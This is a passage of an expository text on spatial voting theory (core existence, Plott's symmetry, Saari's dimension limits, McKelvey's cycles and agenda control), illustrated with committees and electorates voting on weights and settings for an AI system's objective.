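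If a change takes 67 votes, the harmlessness and humour blocs together are one vote short. Every winning coalition now includes someone who wants only helpfulness, and the core is the objective with all the weight on helpfulness. This objective is stable, but as far as possible from what 66 of the 100 people want.

### The majority that each dimension requires

For q-rules the limit becomes a condition on the number of votes. The Nakamura number is n/(n − q), rounded up, and it is at least d + 2 exactly when n/(n − q) is greater than d + 1. Multiplying out gives Greenberg's condition:

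q > nd/(d + 1)

In one dimension, a change must therefore win more than half of the votes, in two dimensions more than two thirds, and in three more than three quarters. Apart from rounding, these shares don't depend on the number of voters. The requirements for 100 voters are as follows.

| Dimensions | nd/(d + 1) | Votes required | Nakamura number | Voters needed to stop a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
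| 1 | 50 | 51 | 3 | 50 |
| 2 | 66.7 | 67 | 4 | 34 |
| 3 | 75 | 76 | 5 | 25 |
| 5 | 83.3 | 84 | 7 | 17 |
| 10 | 90.9 | 91 | 12 | 10 |
| 20 | 95.2 | 96 | 25 | 5 |
| 99 | 99 | 100 | Infinite | 1 |

Going from one dimension to two raises the requirement the most, from 51 votes to 67. After that it rises more slowly, because it cannot exceed 100, but each increase lets a smaller minority block a change. A requirement of 96 votes is enough for up to 23 dimensions, but it lets five people keep the current objective against the wishes of the other 95.

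Greenberg also used his theorem to show that for a finite list of T options, q must exceed n(T − 1)/T, which agrees with Nakamura's theorem. Because k weights that sum to one have k − 1 dimensions, a group that chooses weights for k reward functions needs the same majority as a group that picks one of k options. For three reward functions and 100 voters, both groups need 67 votes. This assumes that the first group has convex preferences, while the second may rank its options in any order. Saari's *Unifying voting theory from Nakamura's to Greenberg's theorems* (2014) gives a common explanation for the two limits and for the stability of votes with single-peaked preferences.

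If no voter has a veto, the Nakamura number is at most the number of voters, so guaranteeing a core in d dimensions requires at least d + 2 voters. A nine-member board that requires eight votes is guaranteed a core in up to seven dimensions. With eight or more dimensions, the board is guaranteed a core only under a rule that gives someone a veto, such as unanimity.

### When the premises fail

Each premise of the theorem is necessary. Each example below has at most one dimension and uses a voting rule that would guarantee a nonempty core there if all the premises held.

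The first example uses a space that is not convex. Three people choose by majority rule the hour at which an AI system goes offline every day for updates. Their favourite times are midnight, 08:00 and 16:00, and each prefers times nearer to their own, counted around the clock. Times of day have one dimension but form a circle, which does not contain the straight segments between its points. Each favourite loses to the time twelve hours later, because the other two people's favourites are four hours from that time and eight hours from the favourite it beats. Any other time loses to the nearest favourite, which is preferred by the person who chose it and by the person whose own favourite is farthest away. The core is therefore empty, although three voters with the same kind of preferences on a straight line would always have a non-empty core.

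A list of separate options isn't convex either, which is why three ways of answering medical questions could produce a cycle in the previous section, even though a finite list has no dimensions. The same problem can arise with weights in steps of 0.1. If a committee finds its core among all possible weights and then rounds it, the rounded weights may lose to another set.

As an example of preferences that are not convex, suppose three people decide, again by majority, how fully a system answers medical questions on a scale from 0 to 10. One prefers settings closer to 4. Another always prefers a higher setting. The third thinks half an answer is more dangerous than none, so they like 0 best, like each setting less up to 5, and then like each one more up to 10. They prefer 10 to every other setting from 4 up.

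The first two people vote for 4 over every setting below it. The second and third vote for 10 over every setting from 4 up to but not including 10. The first and third vote for 0 over 10, because the first person is four points away from 0 and six from 10, and the third likes 0 best. If the third person always preferred lower settings to higher ones, 4 would be the core.

Small steps would still leave this committee at 4, because the second person wants to go up from there and the third wants to go down. Only a jump to a much higher setting can get both their votes. Schofield's 1984 theorem on cycles shows that, within the limit on dimensions, there are no local cycles and there is a point that no nearby point beats, even without convex preferences. Local cycles are those that occur in arbitrarily small steps around a point. A committee that allowed only small changes at a time could rely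 on this weaker kind of stability.

An unbounded space can leave the core empty even under unanimity. If there is no upper limit on how much computing power a system may use for a request and everybody prefers more, then every setting loses unanimously to a higher one. This happens even though the preferences are convex and continuous and the rule gives everybody a veto. It also happens if there is a limit but the limit itself is not allowed. Similarly, Kumabe and Mihara's version of Nakamura's theorem covers only finite lists because acyclic preferences do not guarantee a best option among infinitely many. Euclidean preferences avoid the problem because each voter has an ideal point, and the convex hulls of these points are bounded even if the space is not.

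Without continuity, even a single voter may have no best option. Someone may want a system to answer as large a share of requests as possible but regard answering all of them as the worst outcome. For any share below 100%, a slightly higher one is then better, so no share is best. Real votes on AI objectives may not meet all of these premises, and convex preferences are the most doubtful of them.

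### Above the limit

Above the limit, the core is empty for some electorates but not for all. Humphreys (2007) stresses this difference in *Existence of a multicameral core*. Three people with ideal points on one line have a core under majority rule, even in a space with a hundred dimensions. Martin and colleagues draw two groups of five voters on a plane, where any three can decide. In one group, a voter's ideal point lies in every triangle formed by three of the ideal points, so it is the core. In the other, three of the triangles have no common point, so the core is empty.

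Schofield (1983), in *The Geometry of Voting*, proved that whenever the number of dimensions exceeds the limit, there are preferences with no core that can all change slightly without creating one, so an empty core is not just a coincidence. The committee of three is an example, because its ideal points still form a triangle after a small move. Whether a core can also survive small changes above the limit depends on the number of voters as well as the rule.

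Humphreys studies votes in which a change must win a majority in each of several groups, as in a parliament with two chambers. If each group has an odd number of members greater than one, the Nakamura number is 3 however many groups there are, so a core is guaranteed only in one dimension. But he proves that a core can exist in as many dimensions as there are groups, provided that people agree enough within each group and disagree enough between groups.

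Suppose three developers and three citizens set two features of an AI system, and a change needs two votes from each group. The developers' ideal points are (0,0), (1,1) and (1,−1), and the citizens' are (10,0), (9,1) and (9,−1). Either group deciding alone by the same two-vote rule would have an empty core, because its ideal points form a triangle. Together they have a core, the segment from (1,0) to (9,0). A move along the segment takes the system farther from everyone in one group, and a move off it loses the votes of at least two people in one group, so neither can pass.

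If both groups had the same three ideal points, two developers and the two citizens who agree with them could always change the setting, and the core would be empty again. Humphreys also finds that with m groups and more than (4m − 2)/3 dimensions, the core is generically empty, meaning it is empty except in special cases that a slight change destroys. This limit allows up to two dimensions for two groups and three for three groups.

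## Plott's symmetry condition and stable points that survive small changes

With an odd number of voters, majority rule guarantees a core only in one dimension, but some electorates have a core in higher dimensions. The economist Charles Plott described these electorates in 1967. He showed that a core point inside the space must be one voter's ideal point, and that the other voters must form pairs whose members want to move in exactly opposite directions. A tiny change in one voter's preferences can destroy this arrangement. Under rules that require more than a simple majority, some electorates keep a core even when everyone's preferences change slightly. This is possible in many more dimensions than those in which the rule guarantees a core.

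### Why the voters must form pairs

At any point other than their ideal point, a voter's gradient is the direction in which a small move brings the fastest improvement. For Euclidean preferences, it points straight at the ideal point. The voter gains from a small move in any direction less than 90 degrees from the gradient. On a plane, a small move at right angles to a line through the current point x therefore benefits every voter whose gradient points to the side the move goes towards. If x is in the core, no line through x can have a majority of the gradients on one side.

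Suppose there are seven voters and any four can make a change. If x is stable, at most three gradients lie on either side of any line through x. If x were nobody's ideal point, all seven gradients would be nonzero, and a line that missed them all would have at least four on one side. So x must be some voter's ideal point. If no two voters share an ideal point, the other six gradients are nonzero.

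Suppose we draw a line along one of these six gradients. If the other five were all off the line, at least three would be on the same side, and turning the line very slightly would put the first gradient on that side too, making four. Another gradient must therefore lie on the line. If it pointed the same way as the first, at least two of the remaining four would be on one side, and a slight turn would add both gradients from the line, again making four. So some gradient on the line must point the opposite way. The same counting shows that if several gradients lie on one line, equal numbers point each way. In three or more dimensions, the same argument works with a plane that contains the line but no other gradients.

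Conversely, any point x with this arrangement is in the core if preferences are convex. A voter who prefers some point y to x also prefers the points between them, including those very close to x, so the voter's gradient at x must be less than 90 degrees from the direction of y. Two voters with opposite gradients can't both meet this condition, so at most one member of each pair votes for y, and y gets at most three votes.

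Duggan and Fey (2004), in *Electoral Competition with Policy-Motivated Candidates*, add that with an odd number of voters such a core consists of a single point, which beats every other point. If all preferences are Euclidean, the majority also ranks every two points the way the voter at the core does. If this voter is nearer to y than to z, they are on y's side of the perpendicular bisector between the two points. The other voters form pairs on opposite sides of the central voter, so at least one member of each pair is on y's side too. With seven voters, y therefore gets at least four votes. The committee never cycles, and the central voter gets their way in every vote without having any special power under the rules.

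Plott's condition applies to points inside the space. At the edge, some moves are impossible, so fewer voters have to balance one another. Matthews (1980), in *Pairwise Symmetry Conditions for Voting Equilibria*, derived conditions for both cases. Suppose three people set a system's caution and its readiness to give political opinions, and the law forbids any caution below 0. Their ideal points are (−3,0), (−1,2) and (−6,−2), so all three would like less caution than the law allows. The setting (0,0) is in the core, although it is nobody's ideal point and no two gradients are opposed. The first person opposes every change, the second votes only for changes that make the system readier to give opinions, and the third only for changes that make it less ready. If their ideal points move slightly, a core still exists, because the three are in effect voting on one dimension, and the median voter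 decides how ready the system is to give opinions. The same could happen when people choose weights for reward functions and the weights cannot be negative, if a majority would like to penalize humour but the lowest weight they can give it is zero.

### Seven voters, one of whom moves

Saari draws Plott's arrangement for seven voters on a plane. Three lines cross at the first voter's ideal point, and each line has one voter on either side of the crossing. Any other line through the crossing leaves three voters on each side, so the crossing is the core. Saari then moves voter five slightly off their line. Voters two to five now prefer another point to the crossing. The triangles and four-sided figures formed by all the groups of four have no point in common, so there is no core.

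For example, suppose a seven-member committee votes on how cautious an AI system should be and how readily it should give political opinions. The members' ideal points are (0,0), (4,0), (−4,0), (2,3), (−2,−3), (−2,3) and (2,−3), so the core is (0,0). If the member at (−4,0) decides the system should give political opinions a little more readily and moves to (−4,1), then (0.05, 0.4) beats (0,0) by four votes to three.

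| Ideal point | Distance to (0,0) | Distance to (0.05, 0.4) | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0.40 | (0,0) |
| (4,0) | 4.00 | 3.97 | (0.05, 0.4) |
| (−4,1) | 4.12 | 4.09 | (0.05, 0.4) |
| (2,3) | 3.61 | 3.25 | (0.05, 0.4) |
| (−2,3) | 3.61 | 3.31 | (0.05, 0.4) |
| (−2,−3) | 3.61 | 3.97 | (0,0) |
| (2,−3) | 3.61 | 3.92 | (0,0) |

No other setting is in the core either. A core setting would have to be one of the seven ideal points, and each of the six outer ones is a corner of a hexagon, so all the other members want to move inwards from it.

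To beat (0,0), a setting needs the votes of both the member at (4,0) and the member at (−4,1), because the other two pairs are still opposed and give it at most two votes. All the settings that both of these members prefer lie within 0.99 of (0,0), so the first vote can move the committee only about as far as the one member moved. But each of those settings loses to another, and by McKelvey's theorem on majority cycles, a long series of votes can lead much further away.

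A stricter rule requiring five votes would have kept (0,0) in the core after the change, because no setting gets more than four votes against it.

The condition is less plausible in a large electorate. *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar, 1980) extends it to electorates large enough to describe as a continuous distribution. For every cone of directions, the share of voters whose gradients lie in the cone must equal the share whose gradients lie in the opposite cone. If 12% of the public want a system that is both more cautious and readier to give political opinions, 12% must want less of both, and the shares must also match for every narrower range of directions.

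### Even numbers of voters

The symmetry requirement is weaker when the number of voters is even. With six voters, a majority is four, so at most three gradients can lie on either side of a line through a core point. If the core point is one member's ideal point, only five gradients remain, and they can split three and two without any gradient needing an exact opposite.

Suppose five members are at the corners of a regular pentagon and the sixth is at its centre. Any line through the centre has at most three corners on either side, so the centre is the core. The sixth member's position remains the core if every member moves a little, because each corner's reflection through the centre falls between two other corners. As a line turns around the centre, each side alternately gains and loses a corner, so the numbers on the two sides never differ by more than one.

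Some other committees of six have no core. If two members sit at each corner of a triangle, any two corners have four votes between them, and the committee behaves like the committee of three in the first section. Small changes don't give this committee a core.

In three dimensions, even the committee with a member at the centre needs a coincidence for the centre to be stable. Consider the plane that contains the centre and two of the five gradients. Tilting it slightly can bring both gradients to either side, so each side can have at most one other gradient, or four would end up on the same side. That accounts for only four gradients, so the fifth must lie exactly on the plane. Duggan and Fey note that with an even number of voters, a majority core can survive small changes in two dimensions but not in more.

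If the core point is nobody's ideal point, the gradients must again form exactly opposite pairs, even with an even number of voters. For six voters with Euclidean preferences, three lines, each joining two members' ideal points, must all cross at one point. A slight move of one ideal point generally separates the crossings. Four voters are an exception because they have only two such lines, which still cross after a slight move. In the committee of four with ideal points (0,0), (4,0), (0,4) and (4,4), the core therefore stays at or near (2,2) after small changes.

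Duggan (2018), in *Necessary gradient restrictions at the core of a voting rule*, generalizes these restrictions to any required number of votes. For majority rule with an even number of voters in a plane, he shows that the number of gradients in any wedge can differ from the number in the opposite wedge by at most the number of voters whose ideal point is the core point. This limit is one in the pentagon, and the two numbers must be equal if no voter's ideal point is the core point. In cones of three or more dimensions, the difference can be somewhat larger.

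The core is also less attractive when a committee has an even number of voters than when it has an odd number. Bhattacharya and Ciardiello (2022), in *On spatial majority voting with an even (vis-a-vis odd) number of voters*, proved that if the core is a single point inside the space and at most one voter's ideal point, it never beats all the other points. On any line through the core point, unless at least two voters have their best point on the line there, half of the voters prefer to move in one direction and the other half don't, so nearby points in that direction tie with it. A voter whose ideal point is elsewhere has the core point as their best only on lines at right angles to their gradient, so a finite number of such voters can't cover every line.

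In the committee of four, for example, a vote between (2,2) and (2,0) ends in a two-two tie, so the setting already in force stays. The committee therefore can't move directly from (2,0) to (2,2), although three of its members would agree to move to (3,1). With an odd number of voters, any committee that has a core can reach it in one vote.

### Pivotal groups

Schofield and McKelvey (1987), in *Generalized Symmetry Conditions at a Core Point*, extended Plott's condition to any voting rule. A group is pivotal if, however the other voters split into two camps, the group can win together with one of them. The gradients of a pivotal group's members span a line, plane or higher-dimensional space through x. If x is in the core, no direction within that space is an improvement for every voter whose gradient lies in it. The same must hold if we leave out some voters and look for pivotal groups among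 the rest.

If x is stable, no direction can please every member of the pivotal group. To see why, suppose one did. Take a dividing plane through x that contains the group's gradients and no other voter's. The plane splits the remaining voters into two camps, and the group can win with one of them. Tilting the plane slightly puts the group on that camp's side, so they can all agree on a move away from x.

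With seven voters under majority rule, even a group with no members is pivotal, because any split of the voters into two camps puts at least four in one of them. The condition then requires a voter with zero gradient at x, so x must be someone's ideal point. If we leave out that voter, each of the other six is pivotal alone, because the remaining five always split with at least three on one side, and the sixth brings that side to at least four. Each of the six gradients therefore needs another pointing in the opposite direction, as in Plott's condition.

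Pivotal groups are larger when a change requires more votes. If 67 of 100 votes are needed and one voter's ideal point is x, a pivotal group must include at least 34 of the other 99 voters. In 34 dimensions, 34 gradients usually span the whole space, so the condition only requires that the 99 gradients don't all point to the same side of some dividing plane. In 35 dimensions, 34 gradients usually span only a dividing plane, and another gradient must happen to lie on it.

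### How many dimensions a core can survive

Saari found the same limit by counting the voters on each side of a dividing plane. In d dimensions, a plane through x that contains d − 1 gradients can usually be tilted to bring all of these gradients to either side. Since no side may end up with q or more, at most q − d gradients can lie on each side before the tilt. These two groups, the d − 1 voters on the plane and the one voter whose ideal point is x make up at most 2q − d voters. If n is larger than that, every such plane must contain at least one additional gradient, which a small change in preferences prevents. A core point that is some voter's ideal point can therefore survive small changes only if

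d ≤ 2q − n

Saari also proved the converse: for every number of dimensions within this limit, some electorates have a core of this kind that survives small changes. He builds them from Plott's pairs by shifting one member of each pair so that voters alternate with the reflections of other voters, as in the pentagon.

If a change needs q of n votes to pass, the smallest margin by which it can pass is 2q − n. For example, if 67 of 100 votes are needed, the closest successful vote is 67 to 33, a margin of 34. The losing 33 would also have to win over 34 people to become a winning coalition of 67. Saari suggests that each defector must be tempted by a separate issue, which would explain why stability disappears once there are more issues than defectors.

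For majority rule, the margin is one vote with an odd number of voters and two with an even number, so a core of this kind can survive in at most one or two dimensions, respectively. Only whether the number of voters is odd or even matters, so the limit is two dimensions for both a committee of six and an electorate of a million.

A slightly larger requirement makes the number of voters matter a great deal. Saari calculates that if 50.01% of the votes are required, a core can survive in a hundred dimensions with about half a million voters, where the winning side needs a margin of 100 votes. This shows that some electorates of that size have such a core, but not how common they are, which depends on how the voters' preferences are distributed.

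### Guaranteed cores and possible cores

A voting rule may guarantee a core for every electorate, allow a core that survives small changes for some electorates, or leave nearly every electorate without one. The word "generic" can describe either of the last two cases. If the core is generically empty, nearly every electorate lacks one. But when Saari writes that core points generically exist, he means only that some electorates have a core that survives small changes, and he stresses that this does not guarantee a core for any particular electorate.

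Suppose 100 people vote on an objective and a change needs 67 votes. The Nakamura number is 4, so a core always exists in up to two dimensions. In 3 to 34 dimensions, whether one exists depends on the voters' preferences. In more than 34 dimensions, the core is almost always empty if the voters have Euclidean preferences. If the committee is choosing weights that sum to one, there is one fewer dimension than there are reward functions, so a core always exists with up to three reward functions, may exist with 4 to 35, and almost never exists with more.

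An electorate of four blocs of 25 voters, one at each corner of a tetrahedron, has no core in three dimensions because any three blocs can outvote the fourth. It also has no core in 34 dimensions, of which the tetrahedron spans only three, and moving every voter slightly does not create one.

Other electorates have cores that survive small changes in more dimensions. Suppose one person is at the centre, 98 people form 49 opposed pairs around that person, and the last person can be anywhere. Any proposal to leave the centre gets at most 50 votes. After small changes in everybody's preferences, a proposal can win both members of a pair only if it points almost at right angles to the line on which the pair lies. If these lines are in general position, a direction in d dimensions can be at right angles to at most d − 1 of them. The proposal then gets at most 49 + 1 + (d − 1) votes, which is 66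 when d is 17, so this core survives any sufficiently small changes in up to 17 dimensions. Reaching 34 dimensions requires an electorate in which the small imbalances cancel out, as in Saari's construction.

The table compares the two limits for Euclidean preferences.

| Votes required | Core guaranteed in up to | Core can survive small changes in up to |
|---|---|---|
| 51 of 101 | 1 dimension | 1 dimension |
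| 51 of 100 | 1 | 2 |
| 60 of 100 | 1 | 20 |
| 67 of 100 | 2 | 34 |
| 76 of 100 | 3 | 52 |
| 91 of 100 | 10 | 82 |
| 99 of 100 | 98 | 98 |

Raising the requirement from 51 to 60 votes increases the maximum number of dimensions in which a core is possible from 2 to 20, but not the maximum in which a core is guaranteed. At 99 votes, the two limits are equal, so depending on the number of dimensions, either every electorate has a core or almost none does.

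Even when a core survives a small change, it may move, and the objective in force can then be outvoted. In the committee of six, the core is the ideal point of the member at the centre, so if that member's opinion shifts slightly, the old setting loses to one nearer the new ideal point. The committee then has to change the objective whenever this member's opinion changes, which could be expensive if each change means training a new model.

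Saari shows that a core point that is someone's ideal point is generally isolated in this way. Other cores can cover an area. If five voters' ideal points are the corners of a pentagon and a change needs four votes, the core is the smaller pentagon enclosed by the diagonals. A setting well inside this area stays in the core when the voters' ideal points move a little.

### Core points that are nobody's ideal

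When no voter's ideal point is at x, the count has one voter fewer, and the limit usually falls to 2q − n − 1. For 67 of 100 votes, this is 33 dimensions instead of 34. If preferences are Euclidean, Saari's only exception among rules without a vetoer is the rule that requires all but one of the votes, with at least four voters. Its limit is n − 2, the same as when a voter's ideal point is at x. The committee of four is an example of this exception, since the point where its diagonals cross survives small changes in two dimensions. An earlier version of Saari's paper did not include the exception.

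When preferences are not Euclidean, the limit is higher if a change needs more than three quarters of the votes. For five or more voters, it is then

d ≤ 2q − n + (4q − 3n − 1)/(2(n − q))

The additional term is below 1, and the limit stays at 2q − n, unless the rule requires more than five sixths of the votes. With 76 of 100 votes, the term is 3/48 and the limit is 52. In Saari's example of a higher limit, 30 of 35 voters must agree. A core at some voter's ideal point can then survive in up to 25 dimensions, while a core at nobody's ideal point can survive in up to 26 because the additional term is 14/10. The difference grows as the requirement approaches unanimity. If 99 of 100 votes are needed, the limits are 98 for a core at a voter's ideal point and 145 for a core elsewhere.

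The extra dimensions come from points where all the gradients lie in a smaller space. In the example with 35 voters, this space has 24 dimensions and is determined by 24 of the gradients. In 26 dimensions, each of the other 11 gradients must have no component in the two remaining dimensions, which makes 22 conditions. A point in 26 dimensions has 26 coordinates to adjust, so all 22 conditions can be met, and if preferences change slightly, a nearby point meets them instead. In 27 dimensions there would be 33 conditions, too many for 27 coordinates. Moves out of the smaller space can't remove a point from the core, because they start at right angles to every gradient and, if preferences are strictly convex, make every voter worse off.

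This doesn't work with Euclidean preferences. Each voter's gradient points at that voter's ideal point, so all 35 ideal points would have to lie in the same 24-dimensional space, and moving one of them slightly would prevent that whatever x is. Preferences over weights on reward functions are probably not Euclidean, so a core could survive in the extra dimensions, but only in groups that already require more than five sixths of the votes.

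### How the limit was established

Core points that are nobody's ideal also made the general result difficult to prove. For majority rule with an odd number of voters, one only has to check whether the other ideal points pair off around any of a finite number of ideal points. If a core point can be anywhere, the coincidence that creates it could occur at any of infinitely many places. Schofield approached this problem with singularity theory, which studies the exceptional points of smooth functions, and in 1986 he and McKelvey published bounds on the number of dimensions above which the core would almost always be empty.

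Jeffrey Banks then showed that the proofs were wrong. In *Singularity theory and core existence in the spatial model* (1995), he also worked out the dimensions that their approach does imply. Saari points out that this approach, which Banks also used, gives the dimension for something other than the core itself, so its results cover only some of the relevant dimensions. Saari instead described the arrangements of gradients at a core point directly, and published the exact limits in 1997. More recently, Duggan identified a difficulty in the proof of another Schofield result, from 1983.

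Saari's theorem assumes smooth, strictly convex preferences. Without convexity, the same counting still identifies points that no nearby point beats, but a distant point may beat them. In the earlier example, the committee preferred 4 to every nearby setting but preferred 10 to 4.

### When only two people can make proposals

In all these results, anyone can propose any point. If proposers also care about the outcome, a weaker symmetry may be enough. Duggan and Fey studied elections between two candidates who each choose a platform and care which policy results. With an odd number of voters and two dimensions, both candidates may settle on the same platform even though there is no core, and this can survive small changes in preferences.

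The committee of three from the first section is an example. Only settings that B and C both prefer can beat A's ideal point, (0,0), and all of them have more caution and more political opinions. Suppose two candidates compete for the committee's votes, with ideal points at (−5,−1) and (−1,−5). Both want less caution and fewer political opinions than A does. If both propose (0,0), neither wants to switch to a proposal that could win, because every such proposal is worse for both of them.

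Duggan and Fey found that in three or more dimensions, this kind of stability almost never occurs when the candidates want to move in different directions. It requires every voter whose gradient lies outside the plane formed by the two candidates' gradients to be paired with a voter whose gradient points in exactly the opposite direction, as in Plott's condition. With an even number of voters, this stability never occurs in any number of dimensions, even though cores in such electorates are more likely to survive small changes.

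## McKelvey's theorem on majority cycles

An empty core means that every objective loses to some other one, but we can't tell from this how far a series of votes can go. The committee of three in the first section returned to its starting point after three votes and never left the triangle between its members' ideal points. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved that without a core, a series of majority votes can lead from any objective to any other.

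The theorem assumes that voters have Euclidean preferences, that a simple majority can replace any point with any other, that the space has at least two dimensions and no edges, and that the core is empty. Then for any two points x and y, there is a finite sequence of points from x to y in which each point beats the one before it. Another sequence leads from y back to x, so any two points lie on a common majority cycle. Such a sequence can end at a point that every voter likes less than the starting point. In principle, an agenda setter, who alone decides which proposals come to a vote, can therefore reach any outcome.

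### Six votes that leave everyone worse off

Two voters are indifferent between a point x and its mirror image across the line joining their ideal points, because x and the image are equally far from every point on that line. Any point between x and the image is closer to both ideal points than x is, so both voters vote for a proposal just short of the image, although they gain almost nothing.

Suppose the committee's three members, A, B and C, have ideal points at (0,0), (4,0) and (0,4). The committee starts at (1,1), inside the triangle these points form. A chair makes six proposals, each just short of a mirror image. The table gives the exact mirror images.

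| Vote | Pair in favour | New setting | Distance to A | Distance to B | Distance to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | (1,1) | 1.41 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| 1 | A and B | (1,−1) | 1.41 | 3.16 | 5.10 |
| 2 | B and C | (5,3) | 5.83 | 3.16 | 5.10 |
| 3 | A and C | (−5,3) | 5.83 | 9.49 | 5.10 |
| 4 | B and C | (1,9) | 9.06 | 9.49 | 5.10 |
| 5 | A and B | (1,−9) | 9.06 | 9.49 | 13.04 |
| 6 | B and C | (13,3) | 13.34 | 9.49 | 13.04 |

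Each vote leaves the two members in favour almost exactly as well off as before and makes the third worse off. After six votes, the system is far more cautious than any member wanted and much further from all three ideal points than at the start. If every proposal stops 0.01 short of the mirror image, the committee still ends within 0.06 of (13,3), because reflections do not enlarge the shortfalls. All three members would then vote to return to (1,1), completing a cycle of seven votes.

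### From any point to any other

With more voters, the mirror is a line with the current policy on one side and the ideal points of a majority on the line or beyond it. The tutorial *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting* gives an example with five voters. The setter picks three voters to win over, draws a line between them and the current policy, and proposes a point on the voters' side that is closer to the line than the current policy is.

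Miller uses a circle that McKelvey named the yolk to show that such steps can lead anywhere. For an odd number of voters on a plane, a median line has at most half of the ideal points on either side, and the yolk is the smallest circle that meets every median line. If there is a core, all median lines pass through it and the yolk is a single point. Otherwise the yolk has a positive radius r. For the committee of three, the yolk is the largest circle that fits inside the triangle, with centre at about (1.17, 1.17) and radius about 1.17.

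At least three median lines are tangent to the yolk. For any current point x, at least one of these lines has x and the centre of the yolk on the same side. The mirror image of x across this line is farther from the centre than x is, and a majority prefers a point just short of that image to x. The setter can therefore move the outcome farther from the centre as many times as necessary.

A single vote can bring the voters back, because any point beats every point more than 2r farther from the centre. To reach a chosen point y, the setter leads the voters outward until they are more than 2r farther from the centre than y, and then proposes y. At (13,3), the committee of three is about 12 from the centre, so in a seventh vote it would accept any setting within 9.5 of the centre. One of these is (−5,−5), which has less caution and fewer political opinions than any member wants.

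### Other preferences and smaller steps

McKelvey's theorem does not depend on Euclidean preferences. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) assumes only that preferences are continuous and that no two voters have the same preferences throughout any small region. Almost all points then belong to one cycle, unless very restrictive conditions hold at the cycle's boundary. The result covers majority rule and every other rule under which, for each coalition, either the coalition or its complement wins. It does not cover a rule that requires 67 votes out of 100, which can end in deadlock.

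McKelvey's path depends on jumps. A and B both support moving from (1,1) straight down to the line between them, but once the setting is on the line, they don't agree to go further. A single vote that jumps over the line avoids this problem. Miller points out that people often confuse McKelvey's theorem with a 1978 theorem by Schofield about continuous paths, whose steps are arbitrarily small. On a plane, such a path stays essentially within the convex hull of the ideal points, which is the triangle for the committee of three.

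Continuous paths have more freedom in higher dimensions. In *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) infer from Schofield's later work that limiting the size of each change would eventually stop outward movement on a plane but not in higher dimensions. They did not try to prove this.

### A space with edges

Weights on reward functions are usually limited to values between 0 and 1, and such limits can rule out some outcomes. If the committee of three can only choose settings from −15 to 15, it can never adopt (−15,−15), because no permitted setting is farther from any member's ideal point than that point is. A limited space can also have a core on its edge, as in the earlier example with a legal minimum for caution.

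Even so, votes can move the weights a long way. Of the 100 voters from the third section, 34 want all the weight on helpfulness, 33 want it all on harmlessness and 33 want it all on humour. They have Euclidean preferences, and a change needs 66 votes. If the weights start out equal, the following four votes all succeed.

| Vote | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humour | Blocs in favour | Votes in favour |
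|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | | |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% | Helpfulness and harmlessness | 67 |
| 2 | 86% | 0% | 14% | Helpfulness and humour | 67 |
| 3 | 0% | 7% | 93% | Harmlessness and humour | 66 |
| 4 | 4% | 96% | 0% | Helpfulness and harmlessness | 67 |

In the second vote, the humour bloc accepts a much less balanced mixture because it contains a little humour. Further votes like this can bring the weight on any one quality as close to 100% as the setter likes. They cannot reach 100%, because an objective with all its weight on one quality is as far as possible from what the other two blocs want. No series of votes can leave everybody worse off in this example, because any move within the triangle of possible weights brings the objective closer to what at least one bloc wants.

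### Riker's reading and how far a vote can move

In *Liberalism against Populism* (1982), the political scientist William Riker used results of this kind to argue that we cannot infer what the people want from an outcome if the same voters could have produced a very different one under another agenda. He valued elections because they let voters remove officials, not because they express a popular will. On this view, an AI objective that wins a public vote has no better claim to represent the public than others that could have won.

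Feld and colleagues object that this conclusion treats all electorates without a core alike. McKelvey's theorem applies whenever the yolk has a positive radius r, but each vote can move the outcome at most 2r farther from the yolk's centre. If the yolk is small, reaching an extreme outcome therefore takes a very large number of votes. The fastest path outward also jumps back and forth across the space, because the farthest points that beat a given point tend to be on the opposite side of the yolk.

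The committee of seven in the previous section, where one member has moved from (−4,0) to (−4,1), has a yolk with a radius of about 0.25. It would need at least 24 votes to move from (0,0) to a setting 12 units from the yolk's centre, a distance that the committee of three covers in six votes.

Moving towards the centre is much easier. Feld and colleagues show that the setter needs at most two votes to get from any point to any other point closer to the centre, so even a setter with extreme views will find moderate outcomes easier to reach. If members with differing views make the proposals, nobody may be looking for a path outward. McKelvey's theorem proves that such a path exists, but it doesn't predict which proposals members will make or whether their votes will follow it.

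The strength of this objection to Riker's conclusion depends on the electorate. Feld and colleagues expect the yolk to be small compared with the spread of ideal points in most electorates, but they accept that majority rule is "rather chaotic" when the yolk is large. In the committee of three, the yolk covers more than half of the triangle. Riker's worry therefore seems more justified for a small board that sets an AI system's objective than for a large public vote.

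### What the agenda setter must know

To plan the six votes, the chair must know the ideal points of all three members. Suppose the chair believes B's ideal point is (4,0) when it is actually (4,0.5). The first proposal, just short of (1,−1), is then farther from B's ideal point than (1,1) is, so only A votes for it and it fails. A more cautious proposal would stop farther from the mirror image, but the path would then move outward more slowly.

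The organisers of a vote on an AI objective might have this information. Anyone with a list of numbers for each voter, like those Noothigattu and colleagues proposed inferring from the Moral Machine, could use the lists to choose the order of proposals.

The theorem also assumes that voters act on tiny differences. If each member of the committee of three votes for a change only when it brings the system at least 0.4 closer to their ideal point, no pair can agree to leave (1,1). The ideal points of A and B are about 1.41 and 3.16 away from (1,1). A change that both voted for would reduce the sum of these distances to at most about 3.78, but the sum can't be less than 4, the distance between their ideal points. The same calculation rules out the other two pairs.

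### Voters who look ahead

McKelvey's path assumes sincere voting, meaning that people choose the option they prefer in each pairwise vote without considering later votes. If A knew that a vote for (1,−1) would eventually lead to (13,3), A would have a good reason to vote against (1,−1).

Suppose the chair has to announce all the proposals and their order before the first vote, and the members know one another's preferences. The members can then work out what each vote will lead to. The political scientists Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast proved in 1984 that the chair then cannot reach a point that the status quo covers. The status quo covers a point if it beats that point and also beats everything that point beats. Feld and colleagues show that the outcome is then at most 4r farther from the yolk's centre than the status quo. For the committee of three, 4r is about 4.7, so a chair who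 starts at (1,1) cannot reach (13,3).

The order of voting can limit the chair further. Under Anglo-American parliamentary procedure, the status quo normally enters the voting last. The winner of the earlier votes must then beat it, so the committee of three can leave (1,1) only for a setting that at least two members prefer.

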